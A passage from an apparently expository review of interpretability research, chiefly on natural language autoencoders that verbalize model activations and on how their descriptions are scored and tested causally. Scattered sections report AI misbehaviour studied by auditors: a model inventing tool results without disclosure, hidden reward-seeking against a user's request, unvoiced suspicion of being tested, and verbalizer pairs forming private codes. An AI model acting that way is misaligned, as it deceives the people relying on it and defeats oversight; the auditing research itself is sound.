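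Training removed text that carried no information about the activation. In another warm start, the researchers ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add it to every description but dropped it within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was identical in every description, so it could not help the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement can help if it varies with the activation, and the reward then gives the verbalizer no reason to drop it.

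The experiment used one small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 makes true statements much more often, so these percentages may not apply to larger models. Yet its FVE is lower than that of either autoencoder in the experiment, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor guide to truth.

### Identifying a state and describing its role

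Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the test itself and would remain even if the autoencoders improved. Their example is a description with two parts. The first says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, while the second claims to explain its role. The argument runs as follows:

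1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs text that distinguishes it from other activations.
2. A text can do this without correctly saying what the activation does in the model.
3. Each part of the text affects the score only by moving the rebuilt vector closer to the original or further away.
4. A false claim about the activation's role therefore scores as well as a true one if it moves the vector to an equally close point. A claim that doesn't move the vector has no effect on the score, whether it is true or false.
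5. A description is faithful only if the role it gives the activation is the role the activation really plays.
6. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that a description is faithful.

In the example, someone could replace the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only to the extent that the new words moved the rebuilt vector.

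The best reply is that words about a state's role do affect the reconstruction in practice. The reconstructor starts as a language model already trained on English, so a false claim should usually move its estimate in the wrong direction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, the change in the rebuilt activation was enough to make Claude Opus 4.6 give more odd answers. The edit changed only the claim about the reward and kept the topic, so the reconstructor must have responded to more than the topic.

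Šekrst and Geld accept this result but deny that it supports the reconstruction score. In their view, the new word selected a different region of activation space, and the evidence about what that region does came from the model's behavior. A misleading word that selected the same region would have received the same score. They also question whether the state was a belief about rewards, since a representation of the task instructions could have responded to the edit in the same way.

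Their answer seems right about what the score can prove. The reply is still a reason to take the descriptions seriously as hypotheses, because it shows that at least some of the words in them have their ordinary meaning. The evidence is mixed on how often true descriptions also give the best reconstructions.

Some of that evidence comes from deleting individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim about the passage harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests some connection between the score and truth. But deleting a false claim on a related topic did more harm than deleting one on an unrelated topic. Šekrst and Geld argue that both results would be expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness in topic, because true claims are usually the closest. The test covered only claims about the passage, so it gives no direct evidence on claims about the model's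 reasoning.

Bazzani and Mossing provide stronger evidence that descriptions convey real information from activations. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of their 32 phrasings of the questions, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The verbalizer received only the activations, so they must have contained information that was missing from Qwen3-8B's direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader would have had less to gain from the descriptions.

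Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a generator wrote a true account and several others with one or two false details. Readers then ranked the accounts using the autoencoder's description. The score measures how well they ranked them, on a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking.

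For Qwen2.5-7B, readers scored 58 to 74% when they only had to identify the right conversation. When a language model had to distinguish the true account from similar false ones, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same model scored 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

Šekrst and Geld's argument would lead one to expect this pattern. Denamganaï attributes it to the training objective, which compares each estimate with one activation and never requires a description to rule out false alternatives. However, the accounts were about what happened in the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how often descriptions are wrong about an activation's role.

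Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately, so that readers can see which ones the reconstruction score supports. Claims about a state's role would count as hypotheses until someone tested them by changing the state. They also propose reporting the error rate for claims that can be checked against the passage, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that can't.

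### What point reconstruction rewards

The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that this happens even with a perfect reconstructor, because the reconstructor has to give a single estimate when a description fits several activations.

Let *H* be an activation chosen at random from those that fit a description *z*, and let μ(*z*) be their average, or conditional mean. The reconstructor's estimate *u* and the activation both have length 1, so

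‖*H* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2(*u* · *H*),

where *u* · *H* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. Averaging over all the activations that fit the description gives

average loss = 2 − 2(*u* · μ(*z*)).

This is smallest when *u* points in the same direction as μ(*z*), so

lowest possible average loss = 2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖.

The activations that fit the description affect this result only through their average. If a more informative description leaves that average unchanged, the best possible score stays the same.

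Lek and colleagues illustrate this with the description "horizontal" and four equally likely activations in two dimensions, which point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The last row of the table gives another description for comparison.

| Description | Activations that fit | Average | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
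| "Right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |

If the possible directions are right, left, up and down, the explanations "horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out half of them, so they are equally informative. But "horizontal" earns no reward because right and left cancel out in the average.

To reward this kind of information, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, *aH* + *b*ε, and has to remove the noise. The term ε is random noise, and *a* and *b* set the balance between signal and noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1. A description can now help by ruling out activations that the noisy copy leaves possible.

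Suppose the true activation points right and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.50), which is almost as close to up as to right. At the noise level in Lek and colleagues' example, the best estimate without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls below 0.01.

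The verbalizer's reward combines the errors over many noise levels because a single level could be uninformative. A nearly clean copy already reveals the activation, while pure noise leaves only the conditional mean to predict. Over the full range, "horizontal" receives a reward about log 2 (0.69) higher than no description, which equals the information gained by ruling out two of four equally likely possibilities.

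Lek and colleagues compared the two training methods on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The descriptions became about equally useful for answering questions under both methods. The share of unsupported claims stayed near or below its starting level with Flow-NLA, but rose by up to 11 percentage points with the other method.

The derivation doesn't fully explain this improvement, because it shows why some true information goes unrewarded but not why ordinary training adds false claims. Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward unsupported wording if it helps predict the activation, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to the new score too.

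Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding truth more directly. A language model judged the claims that could be checked against the passage, and the verbalizer gained reward for true ones and lost it for false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Using it only for a final 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

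## Checking descriptions claim by claim

A reconstruction score is one number for a whole description, but a description usually contains several claims, some true and some false. Researchers have to check each claim individually to find out which are true.

### Splitting, labelling and counting

A language model judge splits the description into single claims, compares each with the passage the target model read, and labels it. Lek and colleagues use the label "supported" if the passage states or implies the claim, "contradicted" if the two are incompatible, and "unsupported" if neither is true. The judge must quote the words that support or contradict a claim.

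Suppose the passage is "Alice lent Bob a book about whales. He has", and the description makes six claims.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The text is about lending a book | supported |
| The book is about whales | supported |
| Bob lent the book to Alice | contradicted |
| The loan took place in a library | unsupported |
| The next words will say that Bob finished the book | not assessed |
| The model suspects that Bob will keep the book | not assessed |

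Two of the four assessed claims are supported, so the precision is 50%. Lek and colleagues report the complement, the share of assessed claims that are unsupported or contradicted. They also measure how much of the description's text those claims take up, which gives longer claims more weight.

The result depends on how claims are counted. Zhang and Turner, whose *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (2026) is the source of the experiment with false summaries, told their judge to skip any claim it could not determine to be true or false. That rule would drop the library claim and raise the precision to 67%. Their judge could also give partial credit, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

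### Themes, details and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions from the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a mostly reliable judge. They sorted the claims by specificity into themes, entities and details. For a passage about Korean history, a theme claim might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity claim that it mentions a figure named Jungjong, and a detail claim that it contains a certain quotation. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of theme claims, 28% of entity claims and 24% of detail claims were true. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage.

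The descriptions are therefore most reliable about a passage's theme, which is the least informative thing they report because anyone with the passage already knows it. A theme is more informative when it doesn't appear in the passage. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions kept mentioning that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language.

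Repetition is another sign that a claim is reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim made at the final token. Repeated claims were more likely to be true. However, the same verbalizer wrote all ten descriptions from neighboring activations and could make the same mistake each time, so the repetitions are not independent confirmations.

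The reconstructor is a weaker guide to which claims are false. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy in individual passages to identify the false claims.

### Three judges

A description can be useful but mostly false, or true but badly written, so Lek and colleagues score these qualities separately. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plays three judges and sees different material in each role:

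- The **usefulness** judge sees the description and a multiple-choice question, but never the passage. It answers questions about the passage's topic, sentiment or grammar, picks the true continuation from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model will answer a user, refuse or ask for clarification.
- The **source-support** judge sees the description and the passage, and labels the claims.
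- The **writing** judge sees only the description and counts unclear wording, internal conflicts and needless repetition.

One passage gave Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three different real names for him, all invented. The source-support judge marked the names as contradicted by the passage, and the writing judge marked them as inconsistent with each other. The inconsistency is a helpful warning even without the passage, since at most one of the three names could be right.

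A usefulness judge could answer many questions correctly from the general topic alone. To test for more specific information, Lek and colleagues use hard negatives, which are descriptions of closely related passages that call for a different answer. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share almost every word, but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" The judge answers the question about the first passage twice, once with that passage's own description and once with the description of the second. The score is

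log [ *p*(correct answer | own description) / *p*(correct answer | other description) ].

If both descriptions say only that someone lent a book, the judge gives "Alice" the same probability with either one, and the score is 0. If the probability is 70% with the right description and 20% with the other, the score is log 3.5, or about 1.25. This test serves the same purpose for activation descriptions as near misses do for unit descriptions.

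Lek and colleagues built 658 such pairs and retrained autoencoders on three open models with the standard method. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps, so the descriptions became more specific to their passages.

Most of the rise came from the other description misleading the judge more. Without any description, the judge was at 50%, so the right description could add at most log 2, or 0.69. It added 0.31 to 0.49 late in training. The other description lowered the score of the correct answer by 0.91 to 1.86, and this drop has no upper limit. A high score shows that descriptions differ in the right way, but it overstates how much a reader learns from the right one.

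### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

The same judges scored the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. All figures are percentages, and the behavior score is F1 averaged over the three possible responses.

| Target model | Classifying the passage | Choosing the continuation | Predicting behavior | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of text in those claims |
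|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The judge classified 79 to 86% of the passages correctly from descriptions in which more than three-quarters of the claims lacked support. This was possible because the classification questions are about general properties. For example, one autoencoder described a notice from a Korean language program that was giving away Cornell gift cards. The description placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, but a reader could still tell that the text was about Korean classes at an American university.

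In Lek and colleagues' training runs, usefulness and the share of unsupported claims both rose. The correlation between the reconstruction score and an index of unsupported claims and writing defects was between 0.78 and 0.96. Two quantities that both rise over a training run will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The researchers do not settle whether better reconstruction has to come with more false claims.

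Zhang and Turner also saw accuracy fall during training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude models. The Claude models are larger and their autoencoders were trained on different data, and no experiment has separated the effects of these two differences.

Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative training method, limited the rise, but 61 to 73% of its claims were still unsupported or contradicted in the final comparison, compared with 78 to 84% for the standard method on the same three models.

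### What a reconstruction score says about one claim

Dingeto, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures whether the reconstruction depends on a particular claim. A language model replaces the claim with a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description alone. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation from both versions. If *z* is the original description, *z*′ the edited one and *r* the reconstruction score, the effect of the claim is

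Δ*r* = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z*′).

Here *r* is 0 for a reconstruction no closer than chance and 1 for a perfect one. A claim counts as grounded if Δ*r* exceeds a threshold, usually 0.05.

The descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. The true share may be higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The edits also need checking, because one model often rewrote more than the target claim, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

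The score mostly reflects the general subject. Paraphrasing the whole description lowered it only to 0.75, but blanking out the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many words in a description indicate the same subject, so changing one of them barely changes the score. The details may also be missing from the activation. Probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject, so a verbalizer probably has to guess many of the details it states.

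A grounded claim can be false too. Dingeto trained small models on stories made from a template, so the correct description of every activation was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the description put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by 0.10 or 0.11, while changing the correct name, "Mia", lowered it by 0.01. Someone using the reconstructor to check this description would therefore have trusted the two false claims rather than the true one.

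In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words carried information that only that pair of models could use. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded positions fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. Comparing the two reconstructors can expose a code, but these results come from tiny models and a closed vocabulary, so they don't show how common such codes are in large autoencoders.

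Generating more descriptions doesn't help much either. When a judge with access to the passage picked the most truthful of five descriptions from the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

### Training the target model to be checkable

Dingeto's proposed solution, decodability supervision, changes the target model instead of the autoencoder. During the model's training, small linear classifiers read a hidden layer and predict facts from a chosen list, such as whether a given word occurred recently. Their error is added to the usual loss:

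total loss = language-modeling loss + *w* × classifier loss.

This pushes the model to store the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards, in case the classifiers and the model have merely adapted to each other.

In the story experiments, new verbalizers then output the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with a list of 64 words. The verbalizer's claims that one of these words had appeared were correct 44 to 46% of the time, compared with about 6% for an ordinary version of the model.

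A probe was a better source than the verbalizer. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in the description with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. The probe still detected these false words with an AUC of 0.95, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

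The method in effect checks free text against a fixed vocabulary, so it can only check claims that the vocabulary covers. The specially trained model had no advantage on words outside the list. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, so developers would have to maintain it. A fact that can be read from the model is stored there, but the model may never use it.

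### Tests for what an auditor wants to know

Counting true claims measures precision, but a description whose claims are all true can still leave out what an auditor is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing therefore built tests around facts that a description should reveal.

Their latent-knowledge test, the one with bloggers, books and essay writers, covers what a model has inferred but doesn't report well. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. A judge then read descriptions of four to eight activations from each document and estimated how strongly the descriptions pointed to each possible answer.

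The hint test checks whether a description reveals why a model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B was given 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The hint had misled the model if it chose the marked option but answered correctly when the researchers removed the mark, and had not if it gave the same wrong answer both times. A judge read the description at the final mark and tried to tell which had happened.

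Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test, but it covered only a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing's version is about what the model would have done without the hint, which they can check by running the model again.

For the fabrication test, Bazzani and Mossing gave the model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. They kept the cases in which it reliably invented a result without disclosing it. A judge then searched the descriptions for signs of the invention, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge wrongly found such signs in about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare autoencoders because results varied too much between training runs.

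Longer training helped with some abilities and not others. The table summarizes twelve runs, covering four designs.

| Ability | After the first 100 of 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Revealing a secret word the model was trained to hide | kept improving for most of training |
| Naming a concept the researchers had added to the activations | kept improving for most of training |
| Detecting the influence of a hint | stayed about the same |
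| Inferring a blogger's age group | stayed about the same |
| Naming a technique behind a math answer | declined |
| Inferring a book's period | declined |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some abilities may have stayed flat because the activation contains no more information relevant to them. They cite *Would this change your answer?* (2026), in which natural language autoencoders did not improve predictions of how a model would respond to an edited prompt over reading the transcript alone. Other abilities declined, so an auditor who stops training at the best reconstruction score could end up with a worse tool for some questions.

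### Rewarding accuracy

To reward true claims at the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each description with the passage and four sampled continuations, then give it a score *s* from 1 to 9. They added β(*s* − 5)/4 to the verbalizer's reward, with β set so that accuracy accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The main drawback of this final phase was that the descriptions less often named a concept the researchers had added to the activations.

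The descriptions became vague when the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training, as the notice about Korean classes shows. The new description left out the invented universities but called the notice only an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". The judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit, but the verbalizer still drifted towards them, probably because a wrong detail lowered the score more than a missing one. With the short version, the vagueness score rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

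Making an activation description vaguer rarely lowers its precision, the share of its claims that are true. Recall has the same weakness for unit descriptions. Researchers who report precision should therefore also report a measure of specific information, such as the hard-negative score.

Lek and colleagues decided against using the passage as a training signal because it could bias descriptions away from what the activation alone reveals. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* instead tries to reduce false claims with a method that first reconstructs the passage from the activation. A more accurate reconstruction should improve claims about the text, but not claims about how the model interpreted it.

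### Claims about the model's thinking

All of these accuracy figures are for claims about text. Lek and colleagues' judge leaves out claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their findings to the input passage. Bazzani and Mossing's reward neither encourages nor discourages claims about the model's inner state. But auditors most want to check claims about the model's internals, because they can read the passage themselves.

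The error rate for claims about the text may be a poor estimate of the error rate for claims about the target model's thinking. A verbalizer might get a name wrong because the activation no longer contains it, but correctly report a suspicion that the activation strongly represents. It might also make up the suspicion because suspicion would be plausible given the passage. Denamganaï interprets some results as evidence that descriptions draw on the verbalizer's own processing instead of the target model's.

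In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), Hu and Greenblatt tried to check claims about reasoning. They had open models answer about 900 competition math problems without writing any working, then read the descriptions of the activations just before the answer. Gemma-3-27B answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems correctly. For the correct answers, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at steps that could have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of reasoning. For the 78 wrong answers, 14% of the descriptions contained such hints.

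The difference may not be evidence of real reasoning, because a verbalizer that recovered the problem and the answer could invent plausible steps, and this is easier when the answer is right. To test this, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single fake was usually worse than the real description, but the best of ten fakes allowed an equally good reconstruction.

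In one of the most convincing cases, the description suggested that Gemma had mistaken the problem for one about finding the smallest "pseudoprime", which would exactly explain its wrong answer. But Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake without the description. The explanation may still be correct, but the description added little evidence for it.

Researchers can sometimes check claims about thinking in aggregate, by changing the situation and predicting how often a claim should appear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They read the descriptions for 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if any description expressed this suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, they counted 2 of 50 transcripts as suspicious, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 safety and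 capability tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests they tried.

These results support using the claim to compare groups of transcripts, but they can't confirm it for any one transcript. The rate also depends on which tokens the researchers sample. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than openly in the model's output, and it was absent even from descriptions of tokens next to an open statement of it.

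## Causal tests

To learn what a unit does, researchers have to change its activation and see how the output changes. A description can correctly predict every activation of the unit without showing how the unit affects the output.

### Swapping a neuron's activation

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested Bills and colleagues' GPT-2 XL descriptions by observation and by intervention. For the observational test, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered them.

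The descriptions had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.56, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. F1 correlated at −0.1 with the simulation score among these neurons, but they were chosen for high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

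Each simulation score came from only ten texts, five of them random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only when one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%.

The intervention test requires a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on the described concept. In the paper's example, the neuron's description is "years" and the prompt is "The year after 2023 is". The test has three steps:

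1. Run the model on another prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the first prompt again, but give the neuron the recorded activation.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as the description implies. The real tasks included converting miles to kilometers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Since a layer may spread a concept over many neurons, the researchers ranked neurons by how confidently the GPT-4 descriptions linked them to the concept, then swapped them in groups, starting with the top 1%, then the top 6% and so on up to the whole layer.

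On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. The exception was numbers, where choosing by description beat random choice but did far worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activations best separated the relevant words from the others in the test prompts. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best separated the words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So the layer contained neurons that carried the concept, but choosing by description missed them. The activation-based method had an advantage, though, because it used the words in the test itself.

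The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. This is weaker evidence against the descriptions, because other neurons may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. More recent work is more optimistic about neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behavior on a grammatical agreement task.

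### Describing what a unit promotes

An explanation based only on activating texts may miss what a unit does to the output. For example, one neuron activates on seemingly unrelated prompts about a password cracker and a Gospel, but it contributes "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By that measure, many neurons that seem to have several meanings may have a simple description in terms of their output.

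Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for descriptions of this kind. The explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when researchers amplify a feature, and writes a short description such as "numbers". The researchers then have the model continue new prompts with and without the amplification. A second model computes how likely the description is, given each continuation. The score is

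*S* = average of [log *p*(description | amplified text) − log *p*(description | ordinary text)].

If the description's log-probability rises from −12 to −9, the score is 3, so the amplified text makes the description about 20 times as likely.

A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared features at equal intervention strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's ordinary next-token probabilities and those under the intervention. They adjusted each feature's amplification until the divergence was within about 10% of the target.

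The tests also included two controls: a dictionary of random directions and shuffled descriptions. Trained features with their own descriptions scored higher than either control, especially under stronger interventions. Random directions had no describable effect on the output even in late layers, where trained features scored best.

In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern, so it would look uninterpretable in a test that used only those texts. The two scores rate different descriptions of each feature, one of its inputs and one of its effects, so the correlation does not show that a good description of a feature's inputs predicts its effects poorly.

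*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) measured this more directly by putting the same descriptions through an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplify the feature at four strengths while the model under study continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They do the same with two random features. A judge then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

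They compared the usual descriptions with two kinds that require no search for activating texts. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. Token change amplifies the feature on random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a description from each list.

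For dictionary features from Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, the usual descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time. Descriptions from vocabulary projection passed 57% of the time, and those from token change 55%. The input test reversed this order. For neurons in a Llama model, the usual descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for vocabulary projection and 74% for token change.

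Combining the evidence helped on both tests. For the same Gemma features, adding promoted tokens to the activating texts raised the input pass rate from 57% to 67%, and the best combinations reached about 66% on the output test for residual-stream features. One feature was active on texts about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would reveal alone.

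Both tests are lenient. "The word stop" would almost certainly pass the input test for the "stop" feature, because even one active sentence in five could raise the average. The output test uses random features as alternatives, so a vague description may be enough to pick the right set. A combined description can pass each test with a different half and still be wrong about how the halves fit together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. Their output-based methods can describe a feature only through tokens in the model's vocabulary, and a feature that tracks position in a text, for example, may have no tokens that describe it.

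A description may name the right subject without showing whether the feature controls the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work on features with similar-looking descriptions, only one of which steers the model. A feature's connections to later parts of the network helped predict whether it would steer. This fits AxBench's finding that good detectors can steer badly. By contrast, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by both their triggers and their outputs, and these neurons steered about as well as trained methods.

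### Running a model on its descriptions

If descriptions captured everything important about when features are active, a model should still work when someone replaces the real activations with predictions made from the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia-160M. They first trained a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token. The test then went as follows:

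1. Write a description of every feature from texts that activate it.
2. Give Llama 3 8B a description and a text, and have it predict the feature's activation on the last token from 0 to 10. Repeat for every feature.
3. Rescale the predictions so that each feature is active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is.
4. Keep the 32 highest values, compute the layer's output from them, and run the rest of the model.
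5. Measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

Testing 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions. With every feature simulated, the model did about as well as a version of Pythia trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Replacing the layer's output with zeros gave a similar result, so a predictor that ignored the descriptions and always answered "inactive" would have done almost as well. The transcoder caused some of the drop in performance, since even with its real activations the model did only as well as a version trained on 25% of the data.

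The main problem was false alarms. Even if the predictor correctly rejected 99% of inactive features, it would still mark about 330 of them as active on each token, ten times the number of features that are actually active. To keep false alarms down to the number of active features, it would have to reject about 99.9%. In the measurements it rejected around 80%, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token.

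The rescaling in the third step set low predictions to zero, which removed most of the incorrect ones but also many correct ones. Without rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. Better rescaling might help, since the rewritten model beat the version with zeros when the rescaling used the real distribution of activations instead of an estimate.

Paulo and Belrose later described the results as mostly negative. The results come from a small model and a weak simulator by current standards, but they show how hard it is to simulate a whole layer. A false-alarm rate that looks harmless for one feature becomes serious across thousands of features. Tigges and colleagues got a better result with simulated neurons, but only for strong activations. Detection scores predicted which descriptions would have fewer false alarms and misses, so they are useful for ranking descriptions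 even if a high score is not enough to pass this test.

### Editing an activation description

An activation description concerns a single vector, so researchers can test it by editing the text and changing the vector to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the carrot:

1. Take Claude Opus 4.6's activation *h* at the end of the first line and have the verbalizer describe it.
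2. Change every part of the description related to the rabbit rhyme, so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
3. Have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and subtract the original version from the edited one to get a direction, Δ.
4. Add this direction to the real activation at that one token: *h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.
5. Let the model write the second line.

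Using the difference between the two rebuilt activations cancels any reconstruction error they share. The constant α sets the strength of the added vector. At α = 0.5, the vector is half as long as the activation, which is a large change.

At that strength and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the researchers put the success rate at only about 50%. The edit changed the rhyme but didn't always give the model a coherent new plan, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

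Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan is spread over several tokens, matters more at another layer, or is partly lost in reconstruction. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently led to "mouse" when the autoencoder used the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the added direction might only have made that word more likely. The reward experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although without the formula it always gave an odd one.

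The researchers chose a token at the end of the formula where the descriptions mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting directions and added the average at that token. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit did not swap "odd" and "even" in the text, so promoting an inserted word can't explain the effect.

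The random vector controls for general disruption, since almost any large change might disturb the model's answer. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the edit merely erased the information about the reward rather than turning it into a penalty. Either could lead to an odd number, which is what the user requested and what Opus gives without the formula. A stronger test would edit the description to say that multiples of 10 earn the reward, because erasing the original reward would not make those more common.

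The result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, greatly affected how often Opus gave even numbers, and the experiment did not appear to work on Anthropic's public interface.

### Two readings of a successful edit

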